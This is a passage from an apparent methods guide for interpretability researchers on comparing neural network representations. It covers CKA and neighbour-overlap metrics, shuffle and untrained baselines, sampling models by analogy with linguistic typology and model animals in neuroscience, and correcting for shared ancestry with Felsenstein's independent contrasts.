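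Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. After subtracting each column's average, we take the inner product of the vectors for each pair, which is large when they are long and point the same way. CKA is high if the pairs with large inner products in one network also have large ones in the other. If $X$ and $Y$ are the two centred tables, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F},$$

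where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and it stays the same if we rotate all of a network's vectors together or multiply them all by the same number.

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) looks only at the inputs closest to each other. For each input $i$, we list the $k$ inputs with the nearest vectors in each network, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and find what share of the neighbours are on both lists:

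$$\mathrm{mKNN}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

If a picture of a beagle has ten neighbours in each network and three of them are the same, the picture contributes 0.3 to the average mKNN score. The score ignores how far away the neighbours are. Researchers call mKNN a local score and CKA a global one.

In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams mentions a review that found well over 30 methods for measuring similarity in use, some of which hardly differ. Representational similarity analysis, which is popular in neuroscience, is equivalent to CKA once researchers add the centring step, so a high score on one does not independently confirm a high score on the other. Williams recommends reporting several metrics. Interpretability researchers should too, but they should choose metrics that measure different things, such as CKA and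 mKNN.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that representations in different AI models are becoming more alike as the models improve. Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compared to Plato's ideal reality. Because pictures and text are different views of the same world, they expected even a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text to end up with similar representations.

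Their best-known test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then calculated mKNN with ten neighbours. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. In Barez and colleagues' terms, the hypothesis is a version of strong universality.

### Why unrelated networks can look alike

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger models can score higher on similarity measures without having more in common.

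One is width. Suppose we fill both tables with independent random numbers. Each column of $X$ will still have a small accidental correlation with each column of $Y$. CKA squares these correlations before adding them up, so positive and negative ones do not cancel, and wider tables have more of them. For two tables of equal width, the expected CKA is approximately

$$\frac{d}{n-1+d}.$$

With 1,000 inputs, that is 0.09 for a width of 100, 0.50 for a width of 1,000 and 0.80 for a width of 4,000. When random vectors have many more entries than there are inputs, they are all nearly at right angles to one another. Both tables then have nearly the same pattern of inner products, which raises the CKA score. Width also inflates the scores of networks that are somewhat similar. Gröger and colleagues proved that, in a simple model of two partly similar representations, CKA approaches 1 as width increases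 and the number of inputs stays fixed.

Neighbour overlap does not have this problem. Suppose there are $n = 1,000$ inputs and we list the $k = 10$ nearest neighbours of each input in both networks. If the networks are unrelated, the second network's ten neighbours are effectively a random draw from the 999 other inputs, and each has a 10/999 chance of being on the first network's list. The expected fraction of shared neighbours is therefore $k/(n-1) = 10/999$, or about 0.01, whatever the width of the networks.

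The other reason is depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two networks correspond, so they often compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. In simulations with random numbers, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA score was higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Deeper models also tend to be wider, so the two effects add up.

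### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues estimate the null baseline by mismatching the inputs:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of layers and keep the best score.
2. Shuffle the rows of the second network's tables, using the same shuffle for every layer. The first network's vector for input 1 might now be paired with the second network's vector for input 617.
3. Calculate all the similarities again and keep the best one.
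4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times.

Shuffling keeps each network's vectors, width and depth and removes only the correspondence between inputs. The shuffled scores are therefore inflated as much as a chance score from the original tables would be. Researchers need to choose the best pair of layers again after each shuffle, because when Gröger and colleagues instead corrected each pair separately and then took the best, the result still increased with depth.

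If $b$ of the $K$ shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{K+1}.$$

Suppose we use 199 shuffles and none of them reaches the observed score. Then $p = 1/200$, or 0.005. We add one to both the numerator and the denominator to count the real arrangement, which would be equally likely to rank anywhere among the 200 if the networks were unrelated. This also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify.

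Gröger and colleagues also calculate a calibrated score, because a p-value does not measure how similar two networks are. They sort the real and shuffled scores together from lowest to highest and use the score 95 per cent of the way up (the 190th of 200) as a threshold $\tau$. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated version is $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if the observed score $s$ is below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.50 if the threshold is 0.20, but only 0.17 if the threshold is 0.52.

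The method assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a researcher uses ten frames from each of 100 videos, frames from the same video will resemble each other, and shuffling them individually can make the p-value too small. The shuffle has to preserve such groups.

### What survived

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 204 pairs of vision and language models. Every pair still beat chance on both CKA and mKNN, so global similarity remained. But its tendency to rise with the capability of the language model, which had seemed to show that models were converging, largely disappeared. The table gives the correlation between capability and several scores. Procrustes similarity measures how well one set of vectors fits another after the best rotation, and unbiased CKA uses a formula that already corrects for small samples.

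| Score | Type | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | Global | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, 10 neighbours | Local | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, 100 neighbours | Local | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A version of CKA that depends on the exact distances between very close inputs scored no better than chance for most pairs of models. The models therefore shared neighbouring inputs but not the distances between them. Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, under which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because having the same distances guarantees having the same neighbours, but not the reverse.

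An overlap can be far above chance and still be small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the number of neighbours at ten while increasing the size of the collection searched. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Chance overlap in the larger collection is less than one in a million, so the result is still far above chance, but the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. If a collection contains only a few cars, both models may match a car with those few, whereas in a large collection the vision model can find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine structure.

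This conclusion depends on the scale of the comparison. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are closer to the original input, so the test becomes stricter as the collection grows. In their experiment, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384, but overlap between Pythia models trained from different seeds hardly changed. Although they tested only four such pairs, this suggests that networks trained with the same recipe can share even fine structure. Claims that cover both vision and language models have much less support at that scale.

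### Untrained networks as a baseline

The shuffle test can show that two representations are related, but not that training made them so. Captions about cars often contain the word "car", and even a network with random weights may give them similar vectors because they share a word. Two networks may also process inputs similarly because they have similar architectures. Shuffling removes these similarities along with any that the networks learned, so a score that beats the shuffles could be due to any of them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) treats a representation as a combination of the model and the data it receives, and says that the models alone are unlikely to explain why representations align.

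Researchers can check whether similarity comes from training by giving the same inputs to untrained networks with the same architectures but random weights. Usama and Chang (2026) did this in *Convergence Without Understanding*, using 14 language models and 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. With five neighbours chosen from 799 other problems, shuffling would give an overlap of about 5/799, or 0.006. The untrained models would therefore easily pass a shuffle test, although they had learned nothing.

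Usama and Chang infer that training drives models apart from a similar starting point. The CKA figures alone would not establish this, because trained and untrained models may have different chance levels. Shi and colleagues give the expected CKA after a shuffle as $\sqrt{P_A P_B}/(n-1)$, where $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the effective dimensions of the two representations, roughly the number of directions in which their vectors vary substantially. Training can change the effective dimension without changing the width. Neighbour overlap is better evidence here because its chance level is the same for trained and untrained models.

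CKA values also depend on the analysis. When Usama and Chang grouped the problems by difficulty, the same trained models had an average CKA of 0.830 on the easy problems and 0.897 on the hard ones. Those groups contained only 224 and 201 problems, and smaller samples tend to raise CKA. The 0.864 figure is therefore unsuitable as a standard baseline for other studies.

The score can also fall after training even when the models have learned something in common. Training could replace one shared way of organising the inputs, such as by the words they contain, with another that is only partly shared but more useful.

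Other studies found the opposite order. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) reports that trained encoders, networks that turn inputs into vectors, were 30 to 100 times more aligned than untrained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) uses random noise, image pixels and untrained versions of 79 architectures as baselines. Among trained networks, how much a network had in common with the others correlated at 0.74 with how well it predicted activity in an object-recognition area of the monkey brain. Among untrained networks the correlation was only 0.06, so learning seems to matter here. But untrained networks that had more in common with each other also better matched people's judgements of which object in a group was the odd one out, with a correlation of 0.67. Without the untrained baseline, researchers could easily have credited that whole relationship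 to training.

Nobody has established why the results for these networks differ from those for language models, and the studies used different inputs and measures. Interpretability researchers should therefore recalculate the untrained baseline for each comparison, using the same architectures, inputs, layers and score. This takes little compute because it requires no training. Comparing the networks with the raw inputs, as the vision study did with pixels, can also help separate similarity due to the inputs from similarity due to the architecture. Even if a trained score exceeds all these baselines, it may partly reflect a shared origin, for example if both models were fine-tuned from the same parent.

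### Disagreements over what converges

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues objected in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once by comparing mKNN with CKA. mKNN is local and depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and also depends on how strongly they are related. The difference between the results might therefore have nothing to do with whether structure is local or global.

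To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global score that ignores exact distances. They found each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length, and counted the links that two networks shared. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored above chance, and the score generally rose with capability.

They then gave less weight to links whose lengths differed between the networks. For a link with lengths $D_X$ and $D_Y$, after putting the two networks on a common scale, the weight was

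$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ here sets how much mismatch to tolerate. With $\tau = 0.1$, a link that is 5 per cent longer in one network counts for 0.61 of a full match, and the average global score fell to 35 per cent of its original value. With $\tau = 0.01$, the same link counts for less than 0.01, and the score fell to 5.5 per cent. Local scores fell by similar amounts. A stricter rule was bound to lower the scores, but the rise with capability also weakened. You and colleagues concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

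In October 2026 Shi and colleagues challenged the global part of this conclusion. If all the distances are different, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In their experiments, such links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared, so the score meant to measure global similarity mostly measured local similarity. The remaining shared links were usually more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they became more common in larger models.

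Shi and colleagues also questioned whether Gröger and colleagues had shown that global convergence disappears. The chance level of CKA varies between layers because their effective dimensions differ. When researchers calibrate the best score from many layers, the threshold tends to be set by the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer with the best match. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in Pythia. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families they studied.

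These trends are fragile. Shi and colleagues had only three sizes of LLaMA-1, which can be ranked in only six ways, so no trend in that family could have an exact p-value below 1/6. Even the finding that larger models share more neighbours can depend on preprocessing. Huh and colleagues limited extreme values before scaling every vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues omitted that limit for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, the correlation between similarity and model size changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mKNN.

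Shuffling can therefore correct for chance and still not show whether global similarity grows. Researchers should choose the layers, preprocessing and number of neighbours before they see the scores, then report whether other reasonable choices change the result.

### From similarity to mechanism

Usama and Chang also tested whether models use the information they appear to share. They trained a simple classifier on one model's activity to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied it to other models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the classifier relied on from the models' activity changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of their answers, depending on the test. The shared information only weakly predicted whether answers were correct, and it seemed to have little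 effect on them.

Similarity scores are more useful for deciding where to look for a mechanism. Williams gives the example of biologists who found that mammals with a thicker inner region of the kidney could produce more concentrated urine. This correlation helped them work out how the kidney concentrates urine. Similarly, a researcher who knows how one model performs a task can use similarity scores to choose which layers of another model to examine first.

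## Choosing which models to examine

A researcher who tests only the models that are easiest to obtain will learn little about the rest, even if the test is good. Linguists have argued for decades about which languages to examine, and neuroscientists have argued similarly about which animals to study.

### How linguists choose languages

According to *Phenomenon-based language sampling* (Miestamo, 2025), the first paper devoted to choosing a sample of languages was Bell's in 1978, which borrowed three terms from statistics. The universe is the population that a claim covers. The frame is the part of the universe that researchers can access, and the sample is the set of cases they examine. For a claim about transformer language models, the frame might be the models whose weights anyone can download. Careful sampling can make the sample representative of the frame, but not of models outside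 it.

A convenience sample contains whatever is easy to get, such as the languages whose grammars are on the researcher's bookshelf. It usually overrepresents some language families and regions. Even planned samples can have this fault. *Sampling and genealogical coverage in WALS* reports that the 200-language sample in *The World Atlas of Language Structures* (WALS), a large database, includes too many languages from Eurasia and too few from South America and New Guinea.

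A variety sample is meant to include as many different kinds of language as possible. In 1993 Jan Rijkhoff, Dik Bakker and colleagues proposed drawing one by measuring each language family's diversity from the structure of its family tree, then taking more languages from the more diverse families. A probability sample is meant for statistical tests and estimates of frequency, so its languages should be as independent of one another as possible, which keeps the sample small. Miestamo and Sinnemäki (2025), in *Sampling matters*, put the usual maximum at about 100 languages, whereas variety samples can be much larger.

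A variety sample is better than a probability sample for finding exceptions but worse for estimating how common they are. Suppose that 90 per cent of the models in a frame belong to one family and have a certain mechanism, while the other 10 per cent belong to ten small families of equal size and lack it. If we draw 22 models at random, we have only a 20 per cent chance of including any particular small family. If we instead take two models from each of the eleven families, we are certain to include every small family, but 91 per cent of our sample will lack the mechanism, compared with 10 per cent of the frame. We could correct the estimate by weighting each family by its share of the frame, provided that we knew the shares.

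Linguists also choose languages that they already know have the feature of interest, which Miestamo calls phenomenon-based sampling. For instance, one team studied noun incorporation, in which a noun becomes part of the verb, in 50 languages chosen from about 250 that reportedly have it. This is an efficient way to learn how a rare feature varies, but it can't show how common the feature is. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they choose a model because it performs a task well or because someone has already found a circuit in it.

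Laura Becker and Matías Guzmán Naranjo argue that statistical models now correct for relatedness and contact between languages better than sampling does. Miestamo and Sinnemäki agree, but deny that this makes convenience samples good enough. They argue that no statistical method could work out what other language families are like from a sample such as 190 Austronesian languages and 10 Tupian languages from South America. They recommend drawing a variety sample first and then correcting for relatedness, and interpretability researchers should do the same.

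### Genera and large areas

Languages in the same genus usually share the features that linguists compare, so counting every language gives large genera too much influence. Dryer (2000), in *Counting genera vs. counting languages*, reports that about a third of genera contain only one language, while Bantoid contains 646 and Oceanic 493. Dryer wrote a program that randomly divided the genera equally between two types and then counted the languages of each type. In 15 per cent of trials, one type had more than 60 per cent of the languages.

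Counting genera avoids this distortion, but someone has to decide which languages belong to each genus. In WALS, the languages of a genus must have separated no more than 3,500 to 4,000 years ago, though Dryer describes the groupings as educated guesses.

Public collections of models have the same problem, because popular models have many fine-tuned versions. A random sample from such a collection could consist mostly of models derived from a few originals. Researchers should therefore choose training families first and then models within each family.

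Languages from separate genera can still be alike because of contact. *Large and ancient linguistic areas* (Bickel, 2015) cites an estimate that half of all languages have a neighbour within 30 kilometres, and many shared features cover whole continents. *Computational Typology* (Jäger, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. Languages with more speakers seem to have more distinct sounds, but languages with few speakers and languages with few sounds are both concentrated in Oceania, Australia and the Americas. Within each large area, the trend is weak and can go either way.

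That is why Dryer tested word-order patterns in each of six large areas separately. The boundaries of such areas are debatable, and *Some principles on the use of macro-areas in typological comparison* (Hammarstroem and Donohue, 2014) points out problems with the usual ones. For models, an area might be a group of developers who train on the same web pages or on text generated by the same larger model. If a pattern appears only when we pool models trained on English with models trained on Chinese, it may reflect some other difference between the two groups.

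### A few standard animals

Neuroscientists have more than a million animal species to choose from, but most of them work on a handful, including mice, rats, zebrafish, fruit flies and the worm *C. elegans*. According to *Non-mammalian models in behavioral neuroscience* (Maximino, Silva and colleagues, 2015), the usual reasons are that these animals breed and develop quickly, researchers can alter their genes, and large communities have already collected data on them.

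None of these reasons makes an animal typical. Miller, Hale and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Principles for Next-Generation Neuroscience*, give an example from the dopamine system. In both rodents and primates, a brain region called the substantia nigra sends dopamine connections to the striatum. In primates it also sends them to part of the frontal cortex, but rodents almost entirely lack this pathway. Comparing one rodent with one primate does not show what this difference means for behaviour. To find out, Miller and colleagues say, researchers also need to study closer relatives of each, such as tree shrews and rabbits.

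The choice can be narrow even within one kind of animal. Abramson (2023), in *Why the study of comparative psychology is important to neuroscientists*, notes that there are 38 species of mouse, but neuroscientists treat one as standard, and often a single strain of it, C57BL/6. A study of 30 strains found that some were no more active in the dark than in the light, so someone studying daily rhythms in one of those strains would have found none. Abramson recommends repeating a finding in at least three or four strains and testing related species, such as rats and gerbils.

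The main defence of standard animals is that detailed knowledge accumulates only when many people study the same one. The neurobiologist Marco Gallio, in Northwestern University's *What we can learn from how flies set the thermostat* (2025), says that many years of work on the common fruit fly have produced a more detailed brain map than exists for any other animal. Critics mostly accept this defence. The Transmitter's *Systems and circuit neuroscience need an evolutionary perspective* calls the traditional species invaluable, and says that nobody knows how many others researchers need to study before they can call a circuit general. Maximino and colleagues would keep the standard animals but add "reference species" from widely separated groups, which researchers would use for comparison without assuming that any of them can stand in for the rest.

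### A heat sensor in four species of fly

Research on the protein Gr28b.d illustrates both positions. Gr28b.d is a channel in nerve cells of the fly's antenna that opens when the temperature rises. *Robustness and plasticity in Drosophila heat avoidance* reports that common fruit flies (*Drosophila melanogaster*) without the gene did not avoid 30 °C. Restoring the protein only in the antenna's heat-sensing cells restored the avoidance. This was strong causal evidence, and it suggested that the channel's function is to make flies avoid mild heat.

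*Evolution of temperature preference in flies of the genus Drosophila* (Capek, Arenas et al., 2025) compared species from different climates by letting flies choose between 25 °C and another temperature.

| Species | Habitat | Channel opens at about | Response to mild heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D. persimilis* | Cool mountain forest | 21 °C | Avoids it |
| *D. melanogaster* | Near people, almost worldwide | 26 °C | Avoids it |
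| *D. mojavensis* | Hot desert | 29 °C | Approaches it |
| *D. mettleri* | Desert, breeding in cooler soil | 30 °C | Avoids it |

The desert fly *D. mojavensis* preferred 30 to 35 °C, and it lost this preference when Capek and colleagues disabled the channel. The same protein therefore makes one species avoid warmth and another seek it.

Capek and colleagues also swapped the channels between the two species. Common fruit flies with the *D. mojavensis* channel avoided 30 °C but no longer avoided 27.5 °C. *D. mojavensis* flies with the common fruit fly's channel still approached heat, but also approached 27.5 °C, which they normally ignore. So the channel determines the temperature at which a fly responds, but not whether it approaches or retreats.

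The difference may lie in the lateral horn, a brain region involved in innate attraction and aversion. A neuron that carries heat signals branches into the front of this region in the other three species, but not in *D. mojavensis*. *D. mettleri* is especially informative because it is closely related to *D. mojavensis* but avoids heat, so the wiring matches behaviour better than it matches ancestry. The evidence is still a correlation across four species, without a rewiring experiment like the one on sea slugs.

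The original finding about the common fruit fly was correct, but it did not hold for fruit flies in general. Adding only *D. persimilis* would have made the wrong generalisation look stronger, because both species avoid heat. Capek and colleagues found the exception when they included a species from an extreme habitat. Interpretability researchers should likewise include models in which they have some reason to expect the mechanism to fail.

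The case also supports the argument for studying standard animals. Capek and colleagues knew which protein to test because of earlier work on the common fruit fly, and they recognised the neurons in the desert fly by comparing them with the common fruit fly's brain map. Interpretability researchers should therefore keep working out circuits in detail in standard models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, as long as they test the results in other models.

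### The usual sample of models

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding circuits, was tested in July 2026 on six models that are fairly typical of the field: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-2. They come from different developers and cover the range of architectures that TransformerLens, a popular software library, supports. The library therefore affects which models people study, much as genetic tools affect which animals neuroscientists study.

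This is a better sample than GPT-2 alone, but all six models are transformers with fewer than 3 billion weights, and most were trained mainly on English text. None was trained mainly on another language, and none is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its weights. The sample also omits the most capable commercial models because their developers keep the weights private, so any conclusion about those models has to be inferred from others.

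Computing time is not a good reason to stop at six small models. Each circuit search in *CircuitKIT* took between 86 and 366 seconds. Even at 366 seconds per search, searching 24 models of this size three times each would take just over seven hours. Checking and interpreting the results takes much longer, but not every model needs a full analysis.

### Crossing models with programming languages

Adding models helps most when we choose them so that we can tell which of their differences matters. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) examined two code-writing models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, each on both Python and Rust. This makes it possible to separate differences between models from differences between languages.

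Wilam studied 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts, such as the "for" loop. For each one, Wilam wrote prompts that used the concept in many ways and found the neurons that were active on all of them. Other prompts contained the same keyword outside its normal role, for example in a comment. If $A$ is the set of neurons active for the concept and $B$ the set active for the keyword alone, the concept fraction is

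$$\frac{|A \setminus B|}{|A|},$$

the share of the concept's neurons that did not respond to the keyword alone. A concept with 100 neurons in $A$, of which 70 are also in $B$, has a concept fraction of 0.3.

The answer to whether the two models were alike depended on what Wilam compared:

| Question | Result | Same in both models? |
|---|---|---|
| Which concepts have the highest concept fractions? | The rankings correlated at 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust | Partly |
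| In which layers is the concept fraction highest? | Around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen, and 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek | No |
| How does the number of active neurons change across layers for simple keywords such as "import"? | An early spike in Qwen, and a smooth rise from about layer 10 in DeepSeek | No |

In each model, nearly the same layers stood out for both languages, so their position depended much more on the model than on the language. A researcher who found something in layer 18 of Qwen and looked only at layer 18 of DeepSeek would probably miss its counterpart. Concept fractions were two to three times higher for Rust than for Python in both models, so this difference could not be an accident of one model.

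Wilam concludes that universality belongs to the content of representations and not to how computation is organised. That goes too far for a study of two models. The models differ in architecture, training data and starting weights, so the study can't show which of these caused the difference in layers. Their rankings also agree only moderately, and some of that agreement may come from using the same keywords for both models, since Wilam finds that the concept fraction depends on how ambiguous a keyword is. Testing untrained copies of the models would help show how much of the agreement comes from learning.

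The causal evidence covers only Qwen on Python. Wilam removed concept-specific neurons for seven concepts and compared the effect with removing random neurons. Four concepts gave clear results and two gave marginal ones. For "break", removing random neurons had the larger effect. Wilam plans to test a third model next. The study took about 26 hours on one GPU, so other researchers could also extend it without much compute.

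### A sample of 24 models

Suppose we want to test the claim that transformer language models with at least two attention layers continue repeated sequences using a previous-token head and an induction head. The sample below is a variety sample, because we don't yet know enough about where the claim fails for exact percentages to matter. It uses the 160-million-weight version of Pythia as a reference and mostly changes one thing at a time.

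| What varies | Models | Number | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Four existing seeds of Pythia 160M | 4 | Shows how much models differ by chance alone |
| Size | Pythia 14M, 1.4B and 12B | 3 | Changes size while keeping the training data the same |
| Data | New models trained on Chinese text, on computer code, and on English text with repeated phrases removed, two seeds each | 6 | Tests whether the mechanism depends on English or on repetition |
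| Architecture | New models with stored position numbers, with a mixture of experts, and with keys that include the previous token, two seeds each | 6 | Tests designs that might make the usual circuit unnecessary or harder to find |
| Developer | Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, OLMo 1B and the largest open-weight model the team can run | 5 | Adds differences that nobody thought to vary deliberately |

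Several of these models, like the desert flies, are included because they might be counterexamples to the claim. Models that store position numbers, or whose keys already include the previous token, may not need a previous-token head, and models trained without repetition may not need induction. The mixture-of-experts model is included because removing induction heads had such a weak effect in OLMoE.

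Each new recipe needs two seeds because a single odd result could be an accident of the starting weights. If both models trained on code lack the circuit and all four reference seeds have it, the data are the likely cause. If only one of the two lacks it, we should train more seeds before drawing a conclusion. We can't identify causes this way with the developer group, because its models differ in many respects at once.

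Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of factors. For example, training on code might matter only in models that store position numbers. Testing every combination of the four datasets and four architectures, with two seeds each, would take 32 models. It would be more efficient to start with the 24 and then test combinations of only the factors that turn out to matter.

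The team should publish its list of models before examining any of them, and should report those that fail the task instead of replacing them. It should also run the test on a one-layer transformer, which lies outside the claim and should not have the circuit, so finding the circuit there would mean the test is faulty.

Even if all 24 models have the circuit, they don't count as 24 independent successes. If we treat the seven Pythia models as one genus, the sample contains 12 training recipes. Twelve independent successes would give an upper bound of 22 per cent on the share of exceptions, compared with 12 per cent for 24. Even 22 per cent is optimistic, because the new models share either data or architecture with Pythia and the bound assumes a random draw from the population. A more accurate report would say that the team found the circuit under every change it tried, and would list the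 changes.

### What it costs to fill the gaps

Half of these 24 models do not exist yet, so the team would have to train them. As a rule of thumb, training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The table assumes that a GPU performs roughly $10^{14}$ useful operations per second and costs roughly $2 an hour to rent.

| Weights | Training tokens | GPU-hours per model | Cost of 12 models |
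|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 20 billion | 53 | $1,300 |
| 1.4 billion | 28 billion | 650 | $16,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 16,000 | $390,000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.6 million | $39 million |

The smallest models get 20 billion tokens, which was more than enough for induction to appear in Pythia and OLMo. The team could compare these models with Pythia's published checkpoints from the same stage of training. The other rows use 20 tokens per weight, a common guideline, although developers often use many more. Under that guideline, a model with ten times as many weights takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

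The 12 small models would take about 640 GPU-hours in total, less than Bayat Makou and colleagues used to find and test circuits in five existing models. Most university groups could afford that, and many could afford models with a billion weights. A dozen models with 7 billion weights would need a large grant. Only wealthy companies and governments could pay for a dozen with 70 billion weights, and they would have little reason to do so for a single claim about one circuit.

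For larger models, a cheaper option is to continue training an existing model on new data. This can show whether a mechanism survives a change of data, but not whether it would have formed without the original training. Otherwise, researchers have to work with the large models that companies happen to have released.

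## Correcting for common origin

Even a carefully planned sample will include related models, because developers usually prune, merge, or continue training existing networks, or train new ones on much of the same web text. If ten models have a mechanism because they all inherited it from one ancestor, they count as a single success. Anthropologists call this lack of independence Galton's problem.

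### Galton's objection

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a survey of about 350 peoples, in which he had counted how often pairs of marriage customs occurred together. For instance, where a husband lived with his wife's family, he and her family were unusually likely to have rules about avoiding each other. Tylor thought that such associations showed how one custom leads to another. Francis Galton asked how many of the 350 cases were independent. If neighbouring peoples had copied both customs from one another, or inherited both from the same ancestors, Tylor would have counted a single event many times.

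The biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed how badly shared ancestry can mislead a statistical test in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985). A set of 40 species might descend from two ancestors that separated long ago, with each ancestor giving rise to 20 species so recently that they are still very similar. If one ancestor happened to be both heavier and longer-lived than the other, a graph of weight against lifespan shows two clusters, and an ordinary statistical test finds a strong correlation in 40 data points. But the correlation comes almost entirely from the difference between the two ancestors, so there are effectively only about two data points, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly.

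The same thing would happen with 20 fine-tuned copies of a Llama model and 20 of a Qwen model. Any two features that the original Llama model had and the original Qwen model lacked would be strongly correlated across all 40 copies, as long as fine-tuning didn't add or remove them.

### Independent contrasts

Felsenstein's solution was to analyse differences between related species instead of the species themselves. Once two lineages separate, they change independently, so the difference between them reflects only what happened after the split. The method assumes that traits drift at random, so the typical squared difference between two lineages grows in proportion to the time since they split.

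In an imaginary group of four lizard species, A and B separated 2 million years ago, and so did C and D. The ancestors of the two pairs separated 9 million years ago.

| Species | Body length (cm) | Tail length (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 22 |
| B | 12 | 20 |
| C | 18 | 30 |
| D | 20 | 28 |

Across the four species, body length and tail length have a correlation of 0.88. Yet within each pair, the species with the longer body has the shorter tail. The method of independent contrasts takes this into account:

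1. Subtract B from A, which gives −2 for body length and 2 for tail length. The two lineages have had 2 + 2 = 4 million years of separate change, so divide by √4 to get −1 and 1.
2. Do the same for C and D, which also gives −1 and 1.
3. Estimate the ancestor of each pair by averaging the pair. The averages are 11 and 21 for A and B, and 19 and 29 for C and D, so the differences are 8 and 8. The two ancestral lineages had 7 + 7 = 14 million years of separate change. Add 1 for each average, because it is only an estimate of the ancestor, and divide by √16 to get 2 and 2.

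If $u$ stands for the contrasts in body length and $v$ for those in tail length, the corrected correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum uv}{\sqrt{\sum u^2 \sum v^2}} = \frac{-1-1+4}{\sqrt{6 \times 6}} = 0.33.$$

Unlike an ordinary correlation, the formula does not subtract the averages of $u$ and $v$, because the sign of each contrast depends on the arbitrary order in which we subtracted the species. Four species give only three contrasts, so a correlation of 0.33 is practically no evidence of a link.

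The correction can still fail when one event is much larger than the rest. If the two ancestors had differed by 40 centimetres in both traits, the last contrast would be 10 and 10, and the corrected correlation would be 0.96. That correlation would still depend on one event, so researchers should look at the individual contrasts as well.

### Families and trees of languages

Linguists have no reliable dated tree for all the world's languages, so the simplest correction uses only language families. Jäger demonstrates it on a version of Greenberg's Universal 27, the claim that languages with only suffixes have postpositions and languages with only prefixes have prepositions. In a sample of 422 languages, 21 per cent of strongly suffixing languages had prepositions, compared with 92 per cent of strongly prefixing ones.

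In the family model, each language $i$ has a hidden score for each feature, such as its tendency to have prepositions:

$$z_i = f_{\text{family}(i)} + l_i.$$

The model splits each of the two features into a part shared by the whole language family and a part specific to the language. It uses the shared parts to estimate how strongly the features are correlated between families, and the specific parts to estimate the correlation within families. A correlation found only between families might be due to a few accidents of history.

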